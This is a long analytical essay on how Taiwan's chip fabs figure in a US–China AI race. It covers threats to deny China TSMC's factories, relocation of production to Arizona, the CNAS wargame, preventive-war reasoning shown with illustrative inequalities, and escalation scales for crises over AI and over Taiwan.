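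The rest of the package includes preparations for guerrilla resistance, economic sanctions, and a Taiwanese threat to fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland. Washington could also hint that it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia develop nuclear weapons. In return, it would reassure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that China could tolerate the existing situation.

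Taiwan would struggle to make Beijing believe a threat to destroy the fabs. Once an invasion has begun, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's economy without saving the island. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs as soon as an invasion was confirmed. This would make the threat more believable, but Taiwan would have to tell a real attack from a large exercise within hours, and China has surrounded the island with ships several times. A false alarm could destroy the fabs in peacetime.

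The proposal's historical precedent is Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany needed the ore for its war industry, so the precedent supports the proposal only if China wants TSMC's chips for itself. We can learn little from it about a government that would be pleased to see production stop.

### American remarks and Taiwanese replies

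Bloomberg, citing an unnamed American official, reported in October 2022 that the White House had an emergency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its facilities in the worst case. Taiwan News reported that Chen Ming-tong denied any such plan was being prepared and said nobody needed to destroy the fabs, because they would stop as soon as foreign suppliers cut them off. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that none of the military's war games had included an evacuation of engineers.

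Robert O'Brien, President Trump's former national security adviser, went further in March 2023, saying the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. Asked whether the factories would really be gone, he replied, "I can't imagine they'd be intact" (Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023)). He compared the decision to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, after France surrendered to Germany. Taiwanese listeners might not find the comparison reassuring, since that attack killed more than 1,000 sailors of a country that had just been Britain's ally.

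Two months later, Congressman Seth Moulton said Washington should tell China that "we're going to blow up TSMC" if it invaded. Chiu answered that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, according to Taiwan News. A clip of Moulton's remark spread widely on Chinese social media. FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023) reported that the clip left out his statement that he was not advocating the idea. Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later nominated to run policy at the Pentagon, wrote that month that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC intact.

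None of these remarks establishes what the US government would do. O'Brien and Colby were out of office when they spoke, Moulton was one member of Congress, and the only report of an actual plan relies on an anonymous source. *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reports that O'Brien later clarified three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would really destroy TSMC.

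Beijing has exploited the remarks anyway. In 2023 China's foreign minister accused Washington of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". In January 2025 a government spokesperson said that some Americans saw TSMC as meat on a chopping block, to be destroyed if they couldn't have it (Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025)). The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that such talk undermines Taiwanese people's trust in the United States and their will to resist.

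Disabling the fabs would also weaken Taiwan's military. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, a reply to McKinney and Harris, points out that Taiwan needs advanced chips to build its own missiles. It instead recommends an embargo on chip sales to China, which would threaten Chinese industry without wrecking Taiwan's.

### Disabling machines and evacuating engineers

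Governments could also deny China the fabs without blowing them up. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML can remotely shut down its extreme ultraviolet machines. American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML reassured Dutch officials that it had this ability. The Netherlands also ran simulations of an invasion. Bloomberg attributed all of this to anonymous sources, and ASML and TSMC declined to comment.

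A remote shutdown is easier to believe than demolition because Taiwan's leaders would not have to order the destruction of their country's most important industry, and ASML might be able to restart the machines if China's invasion failed. But it would disable only the newest production lines. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips without these machines, so older TSMC lines might still be somewhat useful to China if it could get the other supplies.

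Evacuating engineers would preserve their knowledge and let them work elsewhere. McKinney and Harris want the United States and its allies to announce in advance that they would take in skilled chip workers and how they would get them out quickly. Yadav and Reason think an evacuation is unlikely. Its success would depend on the organisers correctly identifying the irreplaceable people, and on those people being willing to return later if needed. Chinese forces around the island could also stop them from leaving. An early evacuation would be easier, but ordinary Taiwanese could reasonably take it as a sign that Washington expected to lose.

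### Testing the threat with an inequality

The argument for denial treats an invasion as a decision about costs and benefits. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, defends it in these terms, writing that a possible "Silicon windfall" makes invasion more attractive and the loss of computing power makes it less so. A simple inequality captures the two motives. China attacks if:

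pV + D > C

V is the value of working fabs to China, and p is the chance of seizing them in working order. D is the gain from cutting off American chip supply. C is the loss from the war.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate two versions of China. The first mainly wants to use the fabs and thinks it has an even chance of capturing them intact. The second is the runner-up in an AI race and has little hope of running the fabs, but it would gain a lot from slowing the leader.

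| | China wants the fabs | China is the AI runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Value of working fabs, V | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of getting them, p | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gain from cutting off American supply, D | 1 | 12 |
| Cost of war, C | 10 | 10 |
| pV + D without a denial threat | 11: attacks | 13: attacks |
| pV + D when the threat reduces p to zero | 1: does not attack | 12: attacks |

A believable threat to destroy the fabs removes nearly all the benefit for a China that wants to use them, but it hardly affects the runner-up, which expected to get almost nothing from them.

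A promise by Taiwan to destroy the fabs as soon as an invasion begins could even make an attack more attractive. An invasion might not deliver all of D, because it could fail, and undamaged fabs could then resume production within months. Let r be the share of D that China expects from an attack without the promise. If r is 0.7, China's expected benefit is 0.05 × 20 + 0.7 × 12 = 9.4, which is less than the cost of 10, so it doesn't attack. With the promise, China expects the full 12, so it attacks. In general, the promise makes an attack more attractive whenever (1 − r)D is greater than pV.

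This danger is greatest when AGI is a few years away. If the race will be over in six months, a temporary stoppage harms American developers nearly as much as permanently losing the fabs, so r is already close to 1. If the race will last three years, the difference is large, because idle fabs might restart while new ones take two to three years to build. A remote shutdown that ASML could later reverse therefore helps a runner-up less than demolition does.

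A runner-up that wants only to make the fabs useless might not invade at all. Stratechery pointed out that missiles could disable TSMC without a landing. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists tampering with chip factories as one covert way a state might hold back a rival's AI project. In Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*, the analyst Claus Aasholm suggests that China could become the world's largest chipmaker if a war took Taiwanese and South Korean production out of the market. Most of China's output would be older chips, but his theory would also give China a commercial reason to prefer ruined fabs.

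There is little evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions, which suggests that she wanted China to have the fabs. A Chinese Embassy post in 2025, the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, was more threatening. It said that a Chinese satellite system was watching Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters and eight fabs. Domino Theory interprets this as a warning that China could cut off the chips, although the post formally addressed Taiwanese "separatist forces". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that runners-up in a war game regularly turned to military conflict, but the game it cites is Intelligence Rising, so this is not new evidence.

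### China's own losses, American forces and political aims

China would lose TSMC's chips too, so D should measure China's gain relative to the United States, after subtracting the harm to Chinese AI companies. McKinney and Harris would add that destroying the fabs raises C, because Chinese makers of phones, cars and other products would go without chips for years. If the increase in C is large enough, denial can still deter a runner-up.

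That reply was stronger in 2021, before American export controls reduced China's supply of the best AI chips and left it with fewer to lose. Most of the remaining damage would fall on ordinary industry, and a government might accept that damage if it expected a rival to gain permanent superiority.

C also includes the risk of war with the United States, which could turn nuclear. That risk may well outweigh anything China could gain by seizing or destroying the fabs. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that a government would start a preventive war over superintelligence while it still looked like science fiction. But they think a state might take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

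A denial policy could weaken this deterrent. McKinney and Harris want to rely less on the threat of American force, although they would keep some ambiguity about whether the United States would fight. Yadav and Reason warn that once the fabs were gone, Washington would have less reason to launch a counter-offensive. If Beijing expects the same, C falls just as D becomes certain. Denial would then need to be paired with a strong military commitment, which "Broken Nest" was meant to avoid.

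The most common objection is that chips matter little to Beijing compared with Taiwan itself. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that China would want the island just as much if it were poor and agrarian. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, calls the chip industry a weak incentive for an invasion, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also expect political considerations to come first. The inequality can include this by adding a political gain, U:

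U + pV + D > C

If U is far larger than the other benefits, threatening the fabs changes very little. McKinney replies that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded, so its leaders must have judged that the costs outweighed the benefits. If the costs and benefits are now close, a smaller consideration could change the decision.

This answer is reasonable, but it applies to D as much as to pV. If losing the chance to use the fabs could deter Beijing from war, the chance to halt American AI could also push it towards war. A critic who thinks politics settles everything should doubt both effects equally.

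The facilitator could identify the China team's motive by asking whether it would still invade if it knew the fabs would not survive. If the team says no, it wants the chips, and a threat to make the fabs unusable might deter it. If it says yes, it wants either Taiwan itself or a slower American AI programme, and the threat gives it little reason to stop.

### Control without an invasion

Collins and Erickson describe a scenario in which China gains control of TSMC without landing troops, so it might not have to choose between capturing the fabs and losing them.

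The scenario begins in May 2027 with Chinese live-fire exercises around Taiwan. Ships and aircraft must stop in China for inspection, insurers warn shipping companies to stay away, and most air cargo services halt. But Xi personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that deliveries to and from the fabs are safe, as are shipments of coal and gas to the power stations that serve them. Food and fuel run low elsewhere on the island, and the White House declines to send American forces through the exercise zones.

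On 1 August, the heads of a Chinese state investment fund and SMIC make TSMC's chairman a private offer to buy 51% of the company. TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion since the exercises began, so the stake would cost about $153 billion instead of $357 billion. If TSMC and the Taiwanese government accept, Beijing will protect all traffic to and from the island. If they refuse, the exercises may go on for months.

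This plan is attractive because it both raises p and lowers C in the inequality. The staff stay at work, the machines are undamaged, and there is no invasion to set off an automatic denial mechanism. Foreign suppliers might keep dealing with TSMC because their own economies need its chips. Beijing could then sell chips to American AI companies or withhold them, so it would benefit from the fabs and also have the option of D.

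Collins and Erickson consider the scenario unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. Buying a majority of TSMC would be difficult. At the time of their analysis, American investors held 41% of its Taiwan-listed shares, so a buyer who got none of those would need about 86% of the rest to reach 51%. Taiwan's government is the largest single shareholder. Beijing would therefore need Taipei to give in politically, and could not gain control just by buying shares on the stock market.

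Taiwan could make a Chinese takeover of TSMC harder in advance. Collins and Erickson suggest giving Taiwan's government a "golden share" that would let it veto a takeover, like the one Britain holds in Rolls-Royce. TSMC could also give employees shares that they would lose if a Chinese buyer took control. American regulators and courts could block sales that shareholders made under military pressure. Taiwan has resisted Chinese investment before, when it stopped a state-backed company from buying into three of its chip testing and packaging firms after a 2015 bid.

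Beijing would also have to keep the staff. Many TSMC executives are American citizens or have children who are, and several prominent Chinese businesspeople have disappeared from public life after displeasing the Party. In August 2026 a Beijing-linked social media account on Taiwan affairs addressed such worries by proposing that TSMC keep its management independence after unification and gain closer access to the mainland market, 蕃新聞 reported. The account doesn't speak for the government, but its promises make sense only if Beijing wants the fabs to keep working.

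Washington's strongest response would be to stop American and allied companies from supplying a Chinese-controlled TSMC. The fabs would soon be useless to Beijing, but American AI companies would also lose most of their new chips. If China had made its offer because it was behind in the AI race, it would still have slowed the leader.

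## Moving chip production out of Taiwan, and the incentive to act first

A blockade of Taiwan, or the capture or demolition of a fab there, would hurt American AI companies because nearly all their new chips come from the island. The United States could remove that weakness through relocation, which means moving chip production, equipment or engineers out of Taiwan before or during a crisis. Relocation takes years, and both China and Taiwan can see that it would harm them. It can still look like the mildest option open to a US team because it requires no force.

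### What can move, and how quickly

The times in this table are rough, and they come mostly from TSMC's experience in Arizona.

| What moves | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Days to weeks | Aircraft, and Taiwan's consent |
| Engineers | Days to weeks | They need a working fab at the other end |
| Chip designs | Files move at once, but adapting them to another company's process takes years | Each design fits one TSMC process |
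| Chipmaking machines | About a year, if an empty fab is waiting | Installation and tuning |
| Packaging plants | Two to three years | Construction and customer approval |
| Fabs | Two to five years | Construction, tuning and customer approval |
| Supplier network | No realistic date | Suppliers, research and skilled staff are concentrated in Taiwan |

Flying finished chips out of Taiwan is quick but gains little. If the world had about 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and that total was still tripling every year, Taiwan would be making roughly 5 million a month. Airlifting a whole month's output would add about 8% to the installed stock, and most of those chips would have left soon anyway.

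Engineers can leave just as fast, but they can't make chips without a fab. TSMC struggled to get an American workforce to accept its demanding management culture, according to Domino Theory, and relied heavily on Taiwanese engineers flown into Phoenix. Sending more of them would probably help the existing plants there, but it would also take skilled people away from the fabs in Taiwan, so total output could fall for months before it rose.

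Moving machines has the same drawback. TSMC's second Arizona fab has a finished building but will still need about a year to reach volume production after its equipment arrives. A machine taken out of a Taiwanese fab in a crisis would produce no chips at either site during that time.

A new chip plant takes years to reach volume production. TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020 (The Japan Times, 2023), and the first fab there reached volume production about four and a half years later. Later fabs should go faster because the company has learned from the first, but its chief executive still allows two to three years for construction.

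The supply network around the fabs is hardly moving. Six Taiwanese companies build over 90% of the world's AI servers. They are adding assembly plants in the United States and Mexico, but Domino Theory notes that their engineers, research centres and headquarters remain in Taiwan. TSMC's finance chief also expects most of the company's leading-edge production to stay on the island for practical reasons.

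A US team in a nine-month game can rescue some chips and people, but not much else. In a game with two-year turns, a team that orders new plants in the first turn might have chip packaging by the end of the second and a useful number of fabs in the third. The China team can respond throughout that time.

### The game "When the Chips Are Down"

In April 2021, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a game in which the American and Taiwanese teams clashed over moving chip production out of Taiwan. Becca Wasser, Martijn Rasser and Hannah Kelley described it in *When the Chips Are Down* (2022). The game did not involve AGI, but it remains the clearest published example of this disagreement.

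Thirty people from government, industry and civil society met online and formed three teams, each with its own objectives. One team played an American task force drawn from several agencies, and the other two played committees coordinating policy for China and Taiwan.

The story began in January 2025. The United States and China were both trying to build up their own chip industries but still depended heavily on Taiwan for the best chips. After a political crisis over American support for the island, three TSMC plants stopped production. Engineers found corrupted code but couldn't tell whether the cause was a software failure or a cyberattack. The two-month shutdown caused a worldwide shortage.

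The teams then played four one-year turns, ending in 2029. For every action, they had to name a target and the effect they wanted. For example, the China team could attack the air filters of a fab in Hsinchu to stop 2 nm production. CNAS staff used written rules and a simple model of the chip industry to decide which actions succeeded. The model tracked public sentiment, technology levels, companies' financial health, and chip output and demand. Random events brought in actors that no team represented.

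In *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation*, Zafar quotes the report on what each team tried. The Taiwan team wanted to keep things as they were and to make the United States more dependent on TSMC. Wasser, Rasser and Kelley compare this to the Persian Gulf, where the United States protected oil producers in return for access to their oil. The team also tried to keep China dependent, partly to prevent Chinese chipmakers from becoming serious competitors. It offered European countries a stake in the industry.

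The China team mostly used economic measures. It made access to Chinese markets conditional, paid to attract foreign talent and joint research, and bought stakes in TSMC and ASML. It also kept up restrictions on Taiwanese farm exports and tourism. Military force was a supporting tool or a distraction from the longer-term plan.

The American team asked Taiwan to share technology and put leading-edge fabs abroad. The talks failed and soured relations. *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (Barnes, 2022) reports that the American team also wanted to bring chip engineers to safety in the United States, but the Taiwan team resisted because it feared a brain drain. The Americans had assumed Taiwan would go along with their strategy. Wasser told Barnes that whatever they tried alone "really fell flat".

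CNAS (2022) concluded that Taiwan wants to remain the dominant chipmaker because it links its survival to that position. China would probably use economic, political and military pressure short of war to gain control of the industry. Disagreement between Washington and Taipei over where to make chips gives China an opening, and neither government can stop the pressure alone. CNAS advised American officials to temper their hopes that Taiwan would agree to spread its most advanced production widely.

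The finding about acting alone partly reflects the rules, which gave cooperative actions a better chance of success. CNAS also designed the game to study pressure below the threshold of war, so it can't show whether a shortage would lead to an invasion. CNAS acknowledges that the game was played only once. The clash between the American and Taiwanese teams is more convincing because it followed from their objectives and didn't depend on CNAS's rulings.

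Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) objected that the report treated Chinese pressure as a "magic wand" without explaining how it would deliver the chip industry to Beijing. China's economic punishment of Australia had backfired, and years of pressure on Taiwan had not brought unification closer. The criticism is fair, because a China team can buy a stake in TSMC in one move, without the approval from regulators and shareholders that a real buyer would need.

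### Agreements since the game

Taiwan has since agreed to much of what its team refused in the game. TSMC chose Arizona in 2020 and initially committed $12 billion (Faisal 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*). According to the US Department of Commerce, the total rose from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026.

Reports of the groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 disagree about TSMC's total US investment. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported another $100 billion, for a potential total of $365 billion. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (Focal News, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed the total was still $265 billion. The lower figure is safer to use because it is TSMC's own.

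The two governments reached their main bargain in January 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees to help suppliers invest there too. In return, the United States capped its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and promised special terms in any future tariff on chips.

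Those terms reward companies for building in America. While a Taiwanese company is building a US plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. If the plant can make 100,000 wafers a year, the company can import chips equal to 250,000 wafers duty-free during construction. Afterwards it can import 150,000 and make 100,000 locally, so its duty-free supply is still 250,000.

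A company that sells up to this limit makes 40% of its American supply in the United States and can import the other 60%. The Commerce Department's stated goal is also 40%, although Domino Theory describes that goal as covering Taiwan's whole chip supply chain. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had earlier proposed an even split of production for American customers. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, denied that Lutnick had proposed this.

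Taipei still has several ways to slow the move. According to Focus Taiwan, Cheng said the memorandum sets no deadline for the $250 billion. TSMC also needs approval from Taiwan's investment regulator. *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (Han, 2026) covers the regulator's mid-2026 decision to let the company put $20 billion into a fab and packaging plant in Arizona. TSMC's C.C. Wei announced the March 2025 expansion at the White House, and two days later he flew to Taipei, where he promised to speed up 11 new fabs in Taiwan. The game had no team for TSMC, so no player could promise expansion in both places as Wei did.

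The tariffs that pushed Taiwan into the bargain have been unstable. By July 2026 the legal basis for the reciprocal tariffs had lapsed, and Washington turned to the Trade Act of 1974, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). Some Taiwanese goods then faced a 10% duty. Cheng said this rate was not final because it depended on an American investigation into excess manufacturing capacity (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)).

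AI hardware has mostly escaped US chip tariffs. The 25% tariff that took effect in January 2026 covers a narrow band of advanced processors and exempts imports for American data centres. Hsiao (2026) calculates in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the US in the first half of the year almost untouched by the tariff. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). Cheng wanted Taiwan's quotas settled before any wider tariff, and told reporters "the later the better" when discussing the timing of such a tariff (CNA, *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇*, 2026).

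CNAS was therefore too pessimistic about Taiwan's willingness to build abroad, though it was right that Taiwan would try to keep the most important work at home. Its scenario is more outdated in letting Taiwan protect itself by making China more dependent on TSMC, since the US export controls of October 2022 largely ruled this out for the best AI chips.

### The closing-window argument

The shrinking opportunity that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick described in August 2025 depends on both export controls and relocation. Export controls have already reduced what China would lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped, and relocation will eventually reduce what the United States would lose. If China wanted to slow American AI, it would do best to act before relocation has that effect.

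This is an argument for preventive war, meaning a war that a country starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. It needs all of the following to be true:

- Chinese leaders think the United States may soon gain a lasting advantage from AI.
- Losing Taiwan's chips would seriously slow American AI.
- China has little left to lose in Taiwan's fabs.
- Relocation will make an attack on the chip supply much less useful within a few years.
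- Waiting has no benefits that outweigh this loss.
- The gain is large enough to justify a war at all.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't claim that all of these hold. They say political considerations will remain the most important for Beijing, and that AI would add to them. But the argument is easier to judge when each part is considered separately.

The argument is weakest on what Chinese leaders believe, because outsiders can't observe it. Beijing may think the excitement about AGI is overblown. China is working on robotics and exploring routes to advanced AI that don't rely on large language models, such as "brain-inspired" systems. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think faster progress in American laboratories, tighter controls and more heated rhetoric could each force Beijing to reassess. If so, Beijing could change its mind quickly, and Washington might not notice.

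The stock-and-flow arithmetic supports the claimed effect on American AI if the decisive system is at least a year or two away, since the loss of compute is only 22% after six months but reaches 77% after two years.

Export controls have reduced China's stake in Taiwan's fabs, and evidence of shortages in China supports this. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that the country had limited computing power, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, delayed a model because it didn't have enough. But it is an overstatement to say that China has "little left to lose", because Chinese industry still buys ordinary Taiwanese chips, and Washington allows it to buy Nvidia's H200, up to half the volume sold in the United States.

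Beijing has also been reducing its own stake in Taiwan's chip production. In November 2025 it banned American AI chips from state-funded data centres, and it had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. Domino Theory interprets this mainly as a way to gain leverage, but as domestic chips replace those made by TSMC, China also has less to lose from a disruption to TSMC's production.

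If American fabs and packaging plants made 40% of the AI chips that Taiwan now supplies, the two-year loss would fall from 77% to about 46%. If the United States instead made 40% of the whole world's new AI chips and Taiwan made the rest, the loss would be about 51%. The true loss would be larger in both cases because Arizona depends on Taiwanese research and engineers. Even a successful programme would therefore leave China able to do great damage. That ability seems likely to shrink only partly over ten years, rather than disappear suddenly in 2030.

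China could benefit from delaying a war. Its armed forces are modernising and may not be ready today. An analyst cited by Domino Theory says Huawei aims to be 70% self-sufficient by 2028. China's weak economy is another reason to wait.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think that political events in 2027 and 2028 could make the period volatile. The 2027 deadline in Xi's readiness order falls in the same year as a Party Congress that may be his last as leader, and the United States and Taiwan both vote in 2028. These events could equally give Beijing a reason to wait, since the Taiwanese election might bring in a government that it finds easier to deal with.

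The inequality for an attack shows when waiting is better. As before, U is China's political gain, D is its gain from cutting off American chips and C is the cost of war. A runner-up expects almost nothing from captured fabs, so the inequality omits their value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that U is 6 and C falls from 10 now to 6 in five years as China's armed forces improve.

| China's view | D now | D in five years | U + D − C now | U + D − C in five years | Better choice |
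|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is decisive and relocation is fast | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Attack now |
| AI is decisive but relocation is slow | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | Wait |
| AI matters little | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | Wait |

If China would gain from attacking today, it has a reason to hurry only when D is falling faster than C. A closing window affects when a war starts more than whether it starts. China never attacks if U + D − C is negative at both dates, however fast the fabs move.

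The arrival of AGI can also close the window, because D falls sharply once an American company has enough chips to finish building it. If Beijing expects AGI in 2028, it has a reason to act before then, and plants due in 2029 or 2030 hardly change its timing. Relocation creates a separate deadline mainly if Beijing expects AGI in the 2030s. The "slow relocation" row is therefore reassuring only to someone who thinks AGI is more than five years away.

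**Whether chips could justify a war.** Bonny Lin, a China specialist at CSIS, told Barnes that chips would not be among Beijing's top three considerations in using force. The Global Taiwan Institute offers a thought experiment in which Xi could have a reliable supply of advanced chips by accepting Taiwan's permanent separation, a deal he would almost certainly refuse.

That answer shows that Beijing values Taiwan more than it values a supply of chips, but not how much it would value stopping an American AI project it feared. Both objections also date from early 2022, when people worried mostly about chips for cars, phones and weapons. They still give good reason to doubt that the AI race alone would cause an invasion. The closing-window argument more plausibly explains what might lead a government to attack if it was already close to doing so for political reasons.

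### Whether relocation makes Taiwan safer

The same reasoning ultimately favours relocation. If American companies could get enough chips without Taiwan, China would gain little in the AI race by attacking the island. Washington would also have more time in a crisis, because it wouldn't have to choose between escorting convoys and letting its AI companies run short of chips. On this view, the danger comes while the new plants are being built, so it makes sense to build them quickly. Packaging deserves priority because it is the tighter constraint.

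Many people in Taiwan fear the reverse. In polls cited by Domino Theory, a majority think moving production abroad weakens the silicon shield, and over 80% see TSMC's American investments as the result of US pressure. Domino Theory calls this the "onshoring paradox". Moving fabs could make the loss of Taiwan's factories tolerable to the United States, and Beijing might then test whether Washington would still fight, even though the move doesn't make Taiwan easier to seize.

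Building fabs in Arizona weakens one half of the silicon shield, Washington's reason to defend Taiwan, but only slowly, because much of the chip supply will still come from the island in 2030. The new fabs barely affect the other half, China's reason to hold back, which export controls and Chinese self-sufficiency are weakening anyway.

Taiwan's leaders have started to play down the silicon shield. President Lai Ching-te told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that American support was older than the chip industry, and a deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said he was "not a true believer in the silicon shield". The history supports them, because the United States signed a defence treaty with the government on Taiwan in 1954, 33 years before TSMC was founded. But that treaty is no longer in force, and Taiwan's officials have an obvious reason to deny that the fabs ever protected the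 island, because they have just agreed to send fabs abroad.

American officials argue that the investments will tie Taiwan's industry into the US economy and so give Washington more reason to protect it. Goldstein expects the same effect but objects to it. He accepts that American plants should in theory make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but fears that TSMC's spending will work like a bribe and draw the country into a war with a nuclear power. His worry and the onshoring paradox can't both be right about the overall effect. Goldstein's worry is more plausible while the Arizona plants still need Taiwan's packaging, research and engineers, though the paradox would become more plausible if they ever stopped needing them.

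Others want Taiwan to become harder to replace. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a proposal for an "AI shield" that would make the island indispensable for AI infrastructure and governance as well as for chips. It also warned that dominance in chips can bring higher tariffs and costly concessions, much as happened in 2026. Another tabletop exercise, which DIGITIMES covered, led to a call for Taiwan to bring back nuclear power so that a shortage of green electricity would not drive advanced chipmaking abroad. Keeping the fabs in Taiwan would preserve Washington's interest in the island, but it would also leave China a target there if it wanted to slow American AI.

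Much of this disagreement is about Beijing's motive. If China would attack mainly to slow American AI, relocation reduces what it would gain and makes Taiwan safer once the new plants are running. If China wants the island for political reasons, relocation takes away little that it values. Relocation would then mainly affect the losses China expects from a war, which fall if Beijing concludes that the United States has less reason to fight.

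An American promise to defend Taiwan could make up for that. After the 2021 game, Rasser proposed that Taiwan spread its chipmaking abroad in exchange for stronger security guarantees. The January 2026 agreement covers the move abroad. The Commerce Department's fact sheet lists investments, credit guarantees, tariff caps and import quotas, but no commitment to defend the island.

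## Whether tying an AI crisis to Taiwan makes it more escalatory

The United States and China could clash over AI without involving Taiwan, by stealing each other's models or by sabotaging or bombing data centres. They could also go to war over Taiwan while paying little attention to AI. A crisis that combined the two disputes might escalate further than one about AI alone, because a dispute over Taiwan would involve more armed forces and more countries. It might instead escalate less, because both governments have decades of practice at getting through Taiwan crises without a war.

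### Measuring escalation

Escalation is a rise in the violence, scope or stakes of a crisis. Researchers comparing games could record the highest level of force anyone used, how quickly the players reached it, and how many states joined in. A crisis can score high on one measure and low on another. If two governments fire missiles at each other's data centres within a day, force and speed are high but only two states are fighting. A Chinese quarantine of Taiwan could last for months without any deaths and still draw in Japan, the Philippines and every country that buys Taiwanese chips.

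The scale below covers both Taiwan crises and AI crises. The CSIS blockade games had four levels of force, but coast guards were seizing ships even at the lowest, so that scale starts above the theft and sabotage common in AI games.

| Step | Highest force used | Example in a crisis over AI alone | Example in a crisis over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Export ban | Tariffs |
| 1 | Covert, without damage | Theft of model weights | Spying on Taiwan's power grid |
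| 2 | Covert, with damage | Cyberattack that ruins a training run | Cyberattack that stops a fab |
| 3 | Open coercion without shots | Seizure of a ship carrying AI servers | Coast guard quarantine |
| 4 | Limited lethal force | Missile strike on one data centre | Attacks on convoys |
| 5 | General conventional war | Strikes spread to military bases | Invasion, with strikes on Guam and Japan |
| 6 | Nuclear use | Same | Same |

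A fair comparison must also account for the step at which each game began. An exercise that opens with the Chinese coast guard already stopping ships starts at step 3, and an attack on a convoy raises it one step, to step 4. An AI game that goes from stolen weights to a missile strike also ends at step 4, but it has risen three steps, from step 1.

The number of states that enter a war depends heavily on which states have a team. Intelligence Rising normally has no team for Japan, so Japan enters a war only if the facilitator decides it does. The game's global stability score is a poor substitute for these measures of escalation, because it falls when AI products cause domestic unrest as well as when governments attack each other.

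### What Taiwan adds to an AI dispute

Tying an AI crisis to Taiwan could make it more escalatory because sovereignty over the island leaves no obvious room for compromise. Washington and Beijing could agree on quotas for chips or limits on the size of training runs, but only one government can have final authority over Taiwan. The two countries have coped by leaving the question of sovereignty open. An AI crisis could force them to settle it, for example if the United States sent troops to guard TSMC's fabs and Beijing had to either accept American soldiers on the island or remove them.

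The sovereignty claim could also prevent an agreement about AI. After 43 games of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that a good ending often requires the United States and China to promise to preserve the autonomy of each other's government, whoever builds AGI first. They list Taiwan among the disputes that could get in the way, alongside Korea and Russia's annexations, and don't know whether the dangers of AI would make such disputes easier to resolve. A promise to leave each other's territory alone means little while the two sides disagree about whether Taiwan is part of China.

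A crisis over Taiwan would probably also bring in more countries than a cyberattack on a laboratory in California. The United States has a treaty obligation to defend Japan and keeps large forces on Okinawa, about 600 kilometres from Taiwan. China might want to attack those bases early in a war, which would bring in Japan even if Tokyo had not planned to fight. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal test for Japan to fight alongside an ally.

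Chinese, Taiwanese, American and Japanese forces also operate close together around Taiwan, so a collision or a nervous captain's mistake could start a fight. An AI dispute between laboratories on opposite sides of the Pacific creates fewer chances for such accidents.

The last reason to expect more escalation is the deadline. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain if neither did. In the single-round version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. The following invented payoffs illustrate the logic, with the American payoff first in each pair.

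| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

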